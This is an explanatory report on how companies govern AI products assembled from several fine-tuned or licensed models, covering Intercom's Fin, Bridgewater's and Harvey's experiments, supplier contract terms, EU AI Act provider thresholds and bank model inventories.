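# Governing AI products built from many small specialised models

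## What a product made of many small models is

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A company that wants AI in its product usually rents a model from a laboratory like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model stays on the supplier's computers, and the company's software sends it requests and receives answers, an arrangement developers call API access.

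Some companies now build products by splitting the work into steps and giving each step to a small specialised model, one trained or adapted for a narrow job. One model might read scanned forms, another search a document library, and a third write the reply. The company may have trained one itself, downloaded another and licensed the third from a vendor. To govern such a product, someone has to know which models it contains, test them separately and together, trace a bad result to the model that caused it, and decide who is responsible for any damage. A company that rents one large model can leave much of this work to the supplier.

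### Base models, fine-tuning and routers

Few firms train a specialised language model from scratch. Most start with a base model, a general model that somebody else has trained on an enormous body of text, and train it further on examples of the task they need done. This is called fine-tuning. Because it changes the model's weights, firms usually start with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Qwen, from Alibaba, and Kimi, from Moonshot, are two widely used Chinese families of open-weight models.

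Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. A common method, low-rank adaptation, keeps a layer's original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, it holds 25 million numbers. If B is 5,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,000, training adjusts only 160,000 numbers, less than one percent as many. This is a large part of why a mid-sized company can own several specialised models. Nearly everything in each model is someone else's work, and the company's own contribution may be a small file of corrections.

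A product with several models needs a router to select which one handles each request. The router can be a few lines of ordinary code, such as a rule that sends scanned pages to the form reader, or it can be another model. A fixed chain needs less routing because each model's output becomes the next model's input.

With one rented model, the company sends it a long set of instructions and the relevant documents. There is one supplier, one version number and one model to check when an answer is wrong. When a chain of small models does the same job, no model handles the whole task. The model that writes the answer works from what the search model found, and the search model works from the summarising model's version of the question. Each model is cheaper to run and easier to improve, but the product's behaviour now depends on how the models fit together, and no outside supplier has ever seen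 the combination.

### Fin, a product with nine models

The customer-service agent Fin is an unusually well documented product of this kind. The software company Intercom built Fin and renamed itself after the product in May 2026. Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the company on 10 September and put Fin's average resolution rate, the share of customer issues it settles without a human stepping in, at 76%.

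Fin lists nine models. A customer's message first passes through a language detector that covers 45 languages. An issue summariser then reduces a rambling exchange to one answerable question. A retrieval model searches the client company's help articles, a reranker sorts the results, and an answering model, Apex, writes the reply or passes the case to a person. Apex has a lighter variant for phone calls and another for procedures with many steps. Two small classifiers monitor the conversation. One classifies the customer's feedback, and the other, the escalation router, determines when to bring in a person.

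The summariser is an example of specialised models replacing a rented one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 originally did this job, with instructions that had grown to more than 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and over 80 worked examples. The difficulty was that many messages, such as "hello", "brb" or gibberish, contain no question. According to Fin, the team split the job in two. A classifier built on ModernBERT, an open model suited to sorting text, learned from a million examples to tell whether a conversation contains an issue. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 60,000 anonymised samples, then wrote the summary.

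With the Qwen model as the summariser, without fine-tuning, Fin could answer 18.0% of test conversations. With the fine-tuned version it answered 63.4%, compared with 63.3% with GPT-4.1. When the team used the new summariser with live customers, the answer rate fell by 0.1 percentage points and the cost per transaction fell by 12.5%. Intercom had been spending $250,000 a month on this summarising task alone, according to the podcast Chain of Thought.

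The team also trained a variant of the same model only on a narrower set of conversations, which Fin labels "hard resolutions". This variant failed in a way that the similarity score alone would not have revealed. Its summaries matched the reference ones almost as closely as the successful version's did (0.930 against 0.938), but Fin's answer rate dropped to 36.4%. The model had learned to write a summary only when the issue was extremely clear and to produce nothing when the conversation was ambiguous.

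The next two steps find the right text. Fin fetches 40 candidate documents by semantic search, which turns each document into a list of numbers and looks for lists close to the question's. This step favours speed over accuracy. The reranker then reads the candidates more carefully and passes on the best five or ten. Fin's developer used to rent the reranker from the AI company Cohere, but built its own on ModernBERT to cut costs and depend less on a vendor.

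The answering model was the last big part of Fin that Intercom replaced with its own. Until March 2026, Fin wrote its replies with rented models, first versions of GPT and later Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0. *Announcing Fin Apex* reported that Intercom's own model now handled practically all English chat and email conversations. One large gaming client's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. In benchmarks that Intercom gave VentureBeat, Apex scored 73.1%, against 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly a fifth of the cost of using those models directly. Version 2.0 has since increased confirmed resolutions by 8.6%.

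Fin's system includes at least one large model and still uses models from another company. Apex has "hundreds of billions of parameters", the company told VentureBeat, so it is small only compared with the very largest general models. It is built on an open-weight base that the company would not name. Anthropic's models stayed in the wider system after the switch, and Fin replaced them in particular jobs, one at a time. At the launch, Intercom described itself as a very heavy customer of Anthropic, both for the Fin engine and for its engineers' own coding.

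Fin has also become a supplier, and now sells API access to Apex, the retrieval model and the reranker to customers that spend $250,000 a year or more. A company that uses these builds its product on specialised models it does not own.

### Why firms do it, and how long the advantage lasts

Intercom's case for specialised models rested more on competition than on cost. It argued that a firm using the same rented model as its rivals has "no durable differentiation". It had also noticed that progress in general models had stopped helping. Fin's *General intelligence isn’t the bottleneck* reports that three later Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5, did no better than Sonnet 4.0 at answering customers from retrieved documents. If a model is already intelligent enough for a task, paying for more intelligence is wasteful, and further gains come from examples of the task, of which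 Intercom had many more than the AI laboratories did.

A study from finance makes the same argument in more detail. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which five researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater wrote in June 2026, covers six tasks involved in filtering what investors have to read. In three, a model judges relevance: whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helps answer a given question. The other three concern boilerplate, such as finding the line where it begins in an email.

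General models were about 50% accurate when the prompt only stated the task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s. The best model, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%, short of the 80% the investors wanted before they would trust a system in daily work.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. Their first set of labels, bought from vendors who used non-experts, contained many errors. Having investors relabel everything would have cost too much, so the team trained a model on the flawed labels, ran it over the same documents, and sent the investors only the cases where the model's answer differed from the label. After this cleaning and several changes to the training method, the fine-tuned model reached 84.7% accuracy on documents held back from training. It made about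 30% fewer mistakes than the best general model, and its running cost per task was 13.8 times lower.

Bridgewater's researchers ran this evaluation themselves, on their own tasks. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that Bridgewater and Thinking Machines both have an interest in the result; Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service on which the training ran. An answer counted as correct if it matched what Bridgewater's investors would say. That is a sensible standard for Bridgewater, but a general model could learn it only from the prompt. The study is therefore good evidence that a firm can teach a model its investors' judgement, but much weaker evidence that specialised models beat general ones at finance.

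A legal experiment from the same season went less well. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, has a benchmark of 1,250 legal assignments, each with a long checklist. Under its "all-pass" rule, an assignment counts only if the work meets every item. Fireworks AI, which trains and hosts open-weight models, worked with Harvey on a sample of 100 assignments. The team ran Kimi K2.6 through the benchmark, kept the attempts that met the criteria and fine-tuned the model on them. The fine-tuned model passed 15 assignments, up from 11, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 14. The full run cost $84 with the fine-tuned Kimi and $954 with Opus.

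The tuned Kimi was far cheaper than Opus 4.7 and effectively tied with it on quality, at 15 assignments out of 100 against 14. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) note in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, an article in the Financial Times's Arabic edition, that a new Opus came out only days before publication and retook the lead. Harvey (2026) scored that model, Opus 4.8, at 10.4% on the benchmark, up from 7.1% for Opus 4.7. These percentages are not on the same scale as the 100-assignment results, so they do not show exactly where the tuned Kimi would rank. Still, a gain of nearly half in one release is far larger than Kimi's lead of one assignment.

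In August 2026 Harvey presented Tenet, a model fine-tuned from the newer Kimi K3. Tenet came second on the benchmark. Harvey also trained separate models that the main model can delegate tasks to, for merger reviews, extracting data from thousands of documents and searching a firm's past work. By 19 November general models filled the top of the table in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a revised version of the test. Its scores are not comparable with earlier ones, and it does not list Tenet. Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.08%. Muse Ember came second, passing 25% at 12 cents an assignment, so a company's own fine-tuned model is no longer the only low-cost option.

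Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor distinguish the two cases by private knowledge. Specialised models have tended to fall behind when a newer general model arrives, because the new model was trained on more public data and can reach the same answers by reasoning. Bridgewater's lead depends on judgments that outside models have no access to. This distinction seems right, and a firm tempted by a benchmark win can use it to test whether a better general model, given the same documents, would do as well. If it would, the win will last only months, and the firm's real gain is a lower bill.

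### The general argument, and how far the shift has gone

The best-known case for small models is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA. It is about agents, programs that use a language model and other software to carry out tasks in several steps. An agent repeatedly uses its model for the same few jobs, such as parsing a command, filling in a template or calling a tool in an exact format, so most of a general model's range goes unused. A small model tuned for those jobs should therefore be enough, and running one with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Every request the large model answers is also a potential training example for its replacement. The paper suggests logging the requests, removing sensitive data, grouping the rest into recurring tasks and fine-tuning a small model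 for each, with 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb.

The paper takes up two serious objections. The first is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, and so will do better even at narrow tasks. The paper replies that the comparisons behind this claim leave out fine-tuning, and that a well-designed agent has already broken the problem into pieces too simple for deep understanding to matter. The Bridgewater and Fin results fit that reply fairly well. The second objection is that a central supplier benefits from scale, because it keeps its machines busy with everyone's requests, while a firm that runs its own model pays for idle hardware and for engineers to maintain it. On this objection, the paper concedes that "the jury is still out".

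It also estimates what share of the requests in three open-source agents a small model could take over: 60% for MetaGPT, 40% for Open Operator and 70% for Cradle. These are informed guesses based on what each program does, made without replacing any models or taking any measurements.

"Small" is also an awkward label for some of these models. The paper defines a small model as one that runs at a useful speed on ordinary consumer hardware, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10 billion parameters. Fin's summariser is slightly above that limit, at 14 billion. Bridgewater's model is more than twenty times the limit, Apex is far above it, and Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters. The commercial successes so far have come from specialisation, often with models that are small only relative to the largest general models of the day.

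The best public signals of how many firms have followed come from routing services, which match each query to a suitable model from many suppliers. *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, the largest service it describes, had 8 million users and 400 models in May 2026, and that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy it for more than $8 billion. The five most used models on OpenRouter were all open. OpenAI and Google had one each in the top ten, and Anthropic had none.

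OpenRouter's ranking overstates the big laboratories' losses. OpenRouter's customers came looking for a choice of models, while many large buyers deal with a laboratory directly. The ranking also measures use rather than spending, and a model at a tenth of the price has to do ten times the work to bring in the same revenue. Open models can therefore top the ranking while the expensive flagship models still take most of the spending. The firms that have gone furthest remain customers of the laboratories. Intercom kept buying from Anthropic, and Harvey offered its clients Opus 4.8 while training its own model. Mills also found that the laboratories had cut prices since mid-May to win back share, which weakens the main reason for leaving them.

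Many products may well settle on the mixed design. In the same legal experiment, Fireworks AI had an open-weight model, GLM 5.1, do the work and call Claude Opus 4.7 when uncertain, which happened an average of 0.83 times per assignment. Together they passed 18 of 100 assignments, more than either model alone, for $368, about 39% of the cost of using Opus throughout. A company using this design has an owner's duties for the open-weight model and still depends on a supplier for the other.

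### What a large supplier does for all its customers at once

A company that rents a general model buys a good deal of governance along with it, often without noticing. Four services matter most.

1. Testing. The supplier examines each model before release, for ability and for dangerous or unreliable behaviour, and every customer gets the benefit. Anthropic ran its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 with the production safeguards switched on, which brings the tested thing closer to what customers actually use.
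2. Documentation. The supplier publishes what the model is for, how it scored and under what settings, and gives each version a name that a customer can write down.
3. Misuse monitoring. Every request passes through the supplier's computers, so the supplier can look for patterns of abuse across thousands of customers, most of whom would see only one odd message each.
4. Central correction. When the supplier fixes a fault in the model or its safeguards, the fix reaches everybody who uses that version. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic set a high level of effort as the default and let developers change the model's instructions in the middle of a task. Customers did not have to retrain or reinstall anything.

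These services are incomplete. A supplier tests a general model for general purposes and doesn't know a particular bank's lending rules, and its central changes can break things that worked. Still, a downloaded model comes with only some of these services. Its developer may have tested and documented the original, but nobody has tested the version that a company fine-tuned last month. Nobody outside the company watches the requests, and a corrected release does not fix the copy already running on the company's machines. Whoever takes over the models has to replace these services, and the section "Deciding which models to own" covers the cost of doing so.

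### The lender's assistant

An invented example makes the gaps easier to see. Suppose that a mid-sized lender builds an assistant to process loan applications from six models:

| Model | Job | Where the lender got it |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Turns payslips and bank statements into figures | Licence from a vendor |
| Retriever | Finds the lending rules that apply | Open-weight download |
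| Summariser | Writes a short account of the application for staff | Lender's own fine-tuning of a shared base model |
| Credit scorer | Estimates the chance that the applicant will not repay | Lender's own training, in-house |
| Letter writer | Drafts the letter that tells the applicant the outcome | Lender's own fine-tuning of the same shared base |
| Checker | Compares the draft letter with the file | Open-weight download |

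An applicant uploads her documents. The reader extracts her income and debts, the retriever finds the relevant rules, and the summariser combines the two into a page for the loan officer. The scorer takes the reader's figures and returns a probability. After the decision, the letter writer explains it to her, and the checker looks for statements the file does not support. Ordinary code passes the work between the models in that order.

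The lender in this invented case owns the product but knows and controls some parts better than others. It can ask the vendor about the document reader but must largely rely on the vendor's answers. It can inspect and alter the retriever and the checker, though it didn't train them. It knows the credit scorer's training data line by line. Nearly all the weights in the summariser and the letter writer may come from the same downloaded base model, even though a diagram would show them as two independent models. A fault in that base model could affect both the page the officer reads and the letter the applicant receives, and the lender would have to find the fault and retrain both models itself.

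## Deciding which models to own

For any component, a company can rent a general model through an API, fine-tune an open-weight model, or train a model from scratch. The lender in the invented example made this choice separately for each of its six models.

| | Rent through an API | Fine-tune an open-weight model | Train from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | Supplier decides when a version changes or disappears | Company can keep a version as long as it likes | Same as for fine-tuning |
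| Weights and logs | No weights; the company can log its own requests and answers | Both, if it runs the model itself | Both |
| Training data | Only what the supplier publishes | Its own examples, plus whatever the base's developer publishes | All of it, if the company kept records |
| Correcting a fault | Rewrite the instructions or wait for the supplier | Retrain, though a fault in the base may survive | Repair the data and retrain |
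| Cost | A charge per use | Modest training cost, then hardware that costs money even when idle | Tiny for a credit scorer, very large for a language model |
| Staff | Engineers who write and test instructions | Also scientists, and people to run the models | Also people to gather and clean data on a huge scale |
| Watching for misuse | Supplier, across all its customers | Company | Company |

The last column covers a very wide range. The lender's credit scorer learns from a table of past loans and could train on an office computer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an unnamed language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours to train on H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a single run would cost $740,000. Fin's summariser has fourteen times as many parameters. Fine-tuning is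 far cheaper. Fergal Reid, Fin's chief AI officer, told Chain of Thought in February 2026 that the company's standard machine for fine-tuning has eight H200 chips.

A company can also fine-tune a model without running it on its own machines. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built its coding model Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks' hosted platform, both for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for running the model. Such a company decides what its model learns but still depends on a supplier's machines. Its contract should specify who keeps the logs and whether the company can take the weights elsewhere.

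### What a renter gets from the contract

The most valuable term in a supplier's contract is usually the indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses if somebody sues. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), in the version of 13 November, cover API customers against claims that their use or distribution of a model's output infringes a third party's intellectual property, unless the customer knew or should have known about the problem. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such contracts, quotes further exceptions on its page *OpenAI Service Terms*. OpenAI won't pay if the customer had no right to use the input or the fine-tuning files, if the claim concerns trademarks, or if the output came from a third party's offering.

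In the wording that ConductAtlas quotes, Anthropic's indemnity covers the data Anthropic used to train the model, as well as a customer's paid use of the service and its outputs. Mondaq's *Anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers*, a law firm's note on the terms Anthropic announced in late 2023, lists customers' own modifications to the service or its outputs among the exclusions.

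A company that downloads an open-weight model normally has to pay for its own defence if a publisher sues it over something in the base model. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence that permits commercial use, as VentureBeat reported, and the standard MIT text offers software "as is", without any warranty.

How much that matters depends on the product. The invented lender's refusal letters are unlikely to copy someone else's work, but a model that writes code or advertising runs a real risk of doing so. Both indemnities cover only intellectual property, so neither would cover a claim from an applicant whom the lender wrongly turned down, which is the claim a lender should worry about most.

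Other terms favour the supplier. Anthropic can suspend access without liability and change its prices 30 days after posting new ones, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a summary of the terms that took effect in June 2025. Suppliers also retire old models, and customers effectively have only the notice period to test their products with a replacement. A company should therefore check the length of that period before building a product that would take longer to retest. A company that owns its model can run the same version for ten years, but it won't receive upgrades from a supplier.

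Renting a model also means sending data to its provider. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* prohibit the company from training on its customers' content. They also require each side to destroy the other's confidential information on request, except for copies kept to comply with the law or left in automated backups. A lender that can't accept those exceptions for applicants' bank statements has to run the model itself.

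OpenAI's *Business terms* restrict the use of its models' output to develop other models, which affects companies that plan to rent now and own later. Customers may use the output to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models, and may fine-tune models inside OpenAI's own service. The NVIDIA paper's recipe involves training a replacement on the large model's logged answers. Under these terms, the lender could probably do this for an in-house classifier, but it's doubtful that it could for a model that writes letters. Anyone planning to follow the recipe should read the supplier's terms before collecting the logs.

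### The case for owning the whole stack

Eoghan McCabe, Fin's chief executive, thinks companies should go much further than replacing a few components. In Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*, he argued that the winners in markets like customer service and coding "must and will become full stack AI companies". In his view, AI has made software features almost free to build, so rivals can soon match them. Open-weight models have also come close enough to the best closed ones that pre-training, the expensive first stage of building a language model, is becoming a commodity. He thinks records of how real customers responded remain scarce, and a company that owns its model can use them to train it further. He estimated that Fin was a year or more ahead of its competitors.

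Reid's account is probably more useful to a company facing the decision, because his team used to hold the opposite view. For a long time Intercom deliberately avoided fine-tuning. It had tried fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 with live customers and found that better instructions helped more. Then open-weight models became good enough for the simpler jobs, and the team started to care more about controlling exactly what the model did than about extra intelligence.

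Reid's main example is deciding when to hand a customer over to a person. His team had spent a long time writing rules for this into the model's instructions. Such rules pile up because engineers add a special case each time a model does something wrong. Eventually there are fifty, and any of them can disturb behaviour elsewhere. Fine-tuning moved the policy into the model's weights and gave the team finer control over it.

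To own its models, Intercom largely needed more people. Its AI team grew from 10 to 55 in about two and a half years, with plans to double again, and McCabe gave its size as 60 in March 2026. Reid said that setting the training objective was the smaller part of the job. More of the investment went into running the models at scale, on servers rented from Amazon. The company also had to get its customers' permission before training the retrieval model and the reranker on their data, and it let them opt out.

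Cursor, McCabe's other example of a full-stack company, has gone further and is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, according to Cursor's *Composer*. It got access to that compute by selling itself to SpaceX, which completed the purchase in August. Cursor (2026) told its customers that it would have "access to the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". Fin also has a parent company, Salesforce. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a firm that intends to own everything should ask whether it could pay for that alone.

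### Do falling prices undo the case?

After Apex's launch, the investor Tunguz (2026) suggested that its gains may be temporary because general models keep improving. Their prices are also falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

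At that rate, if the owned model's running cost stayed the same, a k-fold cost advantage would disappear after ln k / ln 13 years. Apex's roughly fivefold advantage would last about seven and a half months, and Bridgewater's 13.8-fold advantage would last about a year.

Falling prices also shrink the savings from Fin's summariser. At constant prices, Intercom's old rent for that job comes to $3 million a year. If the price instead falls steadily by a factor of 13 a year, the rent is about $1.2 million in the first year and $92,000 in the second. All future payments together come to about $1.3 million, which would not cover the salaries of many machine-learning scientists for long.

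This calculation understates the case for owning. It assumes a constant amount of work, but rental fees would have risen as a product's use grew. Renters get the full saving only if they switch to a cheaper model whenever one appears, and they must retest the product each time. Owners also benefit from progress, since they can fine-tune newer, smaller base models. Finally, Epoch AI's figure is for general benchmarks, whereas Bridgewater found no general model accurate enough for its investors and so had no adequate model to rent for that job.

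Because prices are falling, it no longer seems worth owning a model just to save money on tasks that general models already do well. There is still a case for ownership when a company has private examples that change the answer, needs a version that doesn't change, or has to be able to inspect and correct the model. For the invented lender, the summariser is a weak candidate because general models summarise well and get cheaper every month. The credit scorer is a strong candidate because nobody else has the lender's repayment records and the lender has to explain the scores.

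### A company that grades its own work

A non-financial drawback of owning every model is that the company has to check models it built itself. When Intercom rented its reranker, it was a customer with every reason to look for weaknesses. After it built its own, the people checking the reranker worked for the company that sold it.

Such a company can get a flattering result without cheating, because it also chooses the test. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives good reasons for using a private benchmark, CursorBench, drawn from the work of Cursor's own engineers. Public coding tests leak into models' training data, and their tasks are unrealistically small. The median CursorBench task changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two popular public tests. But the results depend heavily on the test. On CursorBench, the later Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at its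 default setting (59.2%) and just behind it at a higher one (64.3%). On the public Terminal-Bench, Cursor reported 69.3% for Composer 2.5 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5. On another public test, Composer 2.5 was ahead by two points.

Fin has a similar problem with the word "resolved". It counts a "soft resolution" when the agent has answered and offered to bring in a person, and the customer leaves without replying. Reid said customers explicitly confirm that the answer helped only 30 to 40% as often as they leave this way. His team watches both numbers to avoid building an agent that just gets customers to leave, but nobody outside the company chose that safeguard.

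The usual reply is that a single owner is easier to hold to account. If the lender's six models came from six suppliers, each could blame the one before it in the chain. A company that owns all six has the logs and the weights, can retrain any of them, and can't blame a supplier. The EU's rules give this reply some support. *Beyond Training* reports an argument by one scholar, Kontosis, that the rules place duties on model developers but leave responsibility for harm during use largely unresolved. When the models come from several suppliers, it may therefore be unclear who is responsible for some harms.

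The reply is convincing for failures that have already been discovered, but it doesn't help much before then, because the single owner is also best placed to overlook a failure or keep quiet about it. A full-stack company should therefore keep its testers separate from its builders and give them the power to stop a release. It can also keep running the same tests on a rented general model, which costs little and gives it an outside comparison.

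### What an owner still doesn't know

Few of these companies own as much as "full stack" suggests. A company that fine-tunes someone else's base model knows its own examples but very little about the trillions of words the base model was trained on. If the invented lender's letter-writing model does well on a test set of old letters, the lender can't rule out that the base model was trained on similar ones. If the model behaves strangely, the lender may never learn where the behaviour came from.

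European law widens this gap for open models. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a closed general-purpose model must prepare documentation for companies that build on it, including the type and origin of the training data. The developer of a free, open-source model is exempt and needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, as *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) explains. The exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models. A company that downloads weights is therefore often entitled to less information than one that rents a model, even though it takes on more of the work. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish even the summary.

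The law doesn't require a company to do the impossible when it builds on another developer's model. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) limits the company's responsibility to what it controls. The company documents its fine-tuning data and the documents its system searches, and relies on what the developer supplies for the base model. A company that wants to know more can choose a base model with published training data, though someone still has to look through that data. VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA released two Nemotron models in March 2026 with their training datasets and recipes as well as their weights.

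### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Altering a model can also change a company's legal position. The EU AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the party that develops it and places it on the market under its own name. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

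The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of the result. In the Commission's view this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. Its rule of thumb is:

training compute of the modification ÷ training compute of the original > 1/3

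CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, treats the significant change as the test and the fraction as an indication of it. The European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that a model never counts as new when its original developer continues training it.

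The Commission chose a fraction so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change P, so the ratio of new compute to original compute is roughly the ratio of new tokens to original tokens. If a base model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as two of the Commission's examples were, a company would have to train it on about 12 trillion more to reach the threshold. Hardly any company has that much text about its own business. Reinforcement learning makes the threshold easier to reach, because the model generates much of the material it is trained on.

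Developers often don't publish their training compute. If a company doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, it uses a fallback:

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Compute known, or possible to estimate | One third of that compute |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute unknown, any other general-purpose model | One third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

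The 10²⁵ in the middle row is the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. As of April, the Commission had not committed to updating it, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), and *Beyond Training* (2026) still gave the same figure in September. If the Commission changes the threshold, the fallback changes too.

Most fine-tuning falls far below all of these thresholds. Suppose the invented lender used 10²⁰ FLOP to tune its letter writer, and training the base model took 10²⁴. The tuning used 0.01% as much compute as the base model, and would have to be more than 3,000 times larger to reach a third. If the lender didn't know the base model's compute, and the base model had no systemic risk, the tuning would still have to be more than 300 times larger to reach the threshold.

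Cursor is a very different case because its own training far exceeded the threshold. After a developer spotted Kimi's name in the software's network traffic, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, Kimi, and the rest from Cursor's own training (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). Cursor's share was therefore about three times the base's, or nine times the threshold. Cursor puts its own share at 85% for Composer 2.5, which uses the same base. That is about 5.7 times the base's share, or 17 times the threshold.

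The claim that Cursor became a provider is an inference from the company's rough figures, and Robinson may not have counted compute as the Commission does. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. (The definition is in paragraph 118 of the guidelines, although their cross-references point to paragraph 115.) In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from them, and it isn't clear whether the compute used for the attempts contributes directly. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the Commission would have to disregard eight ninths of Cursor's training compute to bring Composer 2 down to the threshold.

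A systemic-risk assessment counts compute more broadly, including the compute used to generate private synthetic data and to train any weights the company started from. Composer 2's total therefore includes the compute used to train its base model, Kimi K2.5. If that was more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Composer 2's total passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The duties that follow

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. It records what it did and what new data it used, adopts a copyright policy for that data, and publishes a summary of the data. If it is based outside the EU, it also appoints a representative there. The burden is much heavier when the original model has systemic risk, because the modified model then counts as having it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. Since 2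 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A company can't avoid these duties just by not selling the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that models kept in-house may fall under the Act. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a service or that affect people's rights. A lender's letter-writing model could easily qualify. The invented lender avoids the duties because its modification is small, and it should keep the calculation that shows this on file.

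Compute is a crude measure of how much a model has changed, because a short fine-tune can remove a model's safeguards using almost none. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that Hacker and Holweg proposed in 2025 to sort modifications by kind instead. They would treat heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and removing safeguards as substantial, but not instructions, document search or minor fine-tuning. That test would catch small but dangerous changes, but someone would have to decide what counts as "minor", and many more companies would count as providers. Fin, for example, uses other language models as judges in its reinforcement learning, so it would probably be a provider however little compute it used.

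A lender that stays under a third is still subject to the rest of the Act, including its separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a company whose modification results in a high-risk system may become that system's provider, and this rule has no compute threshold. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2027–2028. A lender that assembles its own credit assistant should expect them to apply to the whole product, including downloaded or licensed parts.

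## Listing the models and recording where each came from

A company can meet these duties only for the models it knows it is using, so it needs a model inventory, a list of every model in use with its owner, purpose, version and risk. Compiling the inventory is mostly clerical work, but for a product made of several models, it may be the only document that shows that two of them share a base model or that a vendor's component contains a model.

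### How many models banks list

Banks have long experience of this, because they relied on statistical models for lending and for calculating capital well before language models arrived. Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), a survey of 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, gives these averages:

| Bank's total assets | Models in the inventory | Data fields per model |
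|---|---|---|
| Under €30 billion | 58 | 30 |
| €30–100 billion | 132 | 48 |
| Over €100 billion | 365 | 63 |

The model counts exclude the largest outliers, including six banks with more than 1,000 models each. The longest list had 3,774 models. *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), Risk.net's study of 44 banks, found a similar spread, from inventories of 25–74 models to one of 2,500–4,999 at a very large US bank.

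These counts depend heavily on what each bank calls a model. One bank may list a whole credit-rating system as a single model, while another lists every formula inside it. The invented lender should write seven entries, one for each of its six models and one for the assistant as a whole. The assistant's entry should give the order in which data passes between the models. A single entry reading "loan assistant" would hide the parts that need separate owners and tests.

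Even experienced banks struggle to list all their models. In Deloitte's survey, 90% of respondents agreed that their inventory holds all the information about their models in one place, but only three quarters said that it included at least 75% of their models.

In the 2026 survey by ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, 59% of respondents said their institutions record AI systems in a separate inventory, up from 14% a year earlier. Deloitte found that the same share of banks that use AI, 59%, include it in their main inventory and mark it as AI.

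### Finding every model

Companies usually find models by asking staff. In ProSight's survey, 62% of institutions question staff across the whole enterprise every year to find new models and check the list. But staff won't report a model they don't realise they are using, such as a language detector inside a chat window, so a company also has to look for models itself.

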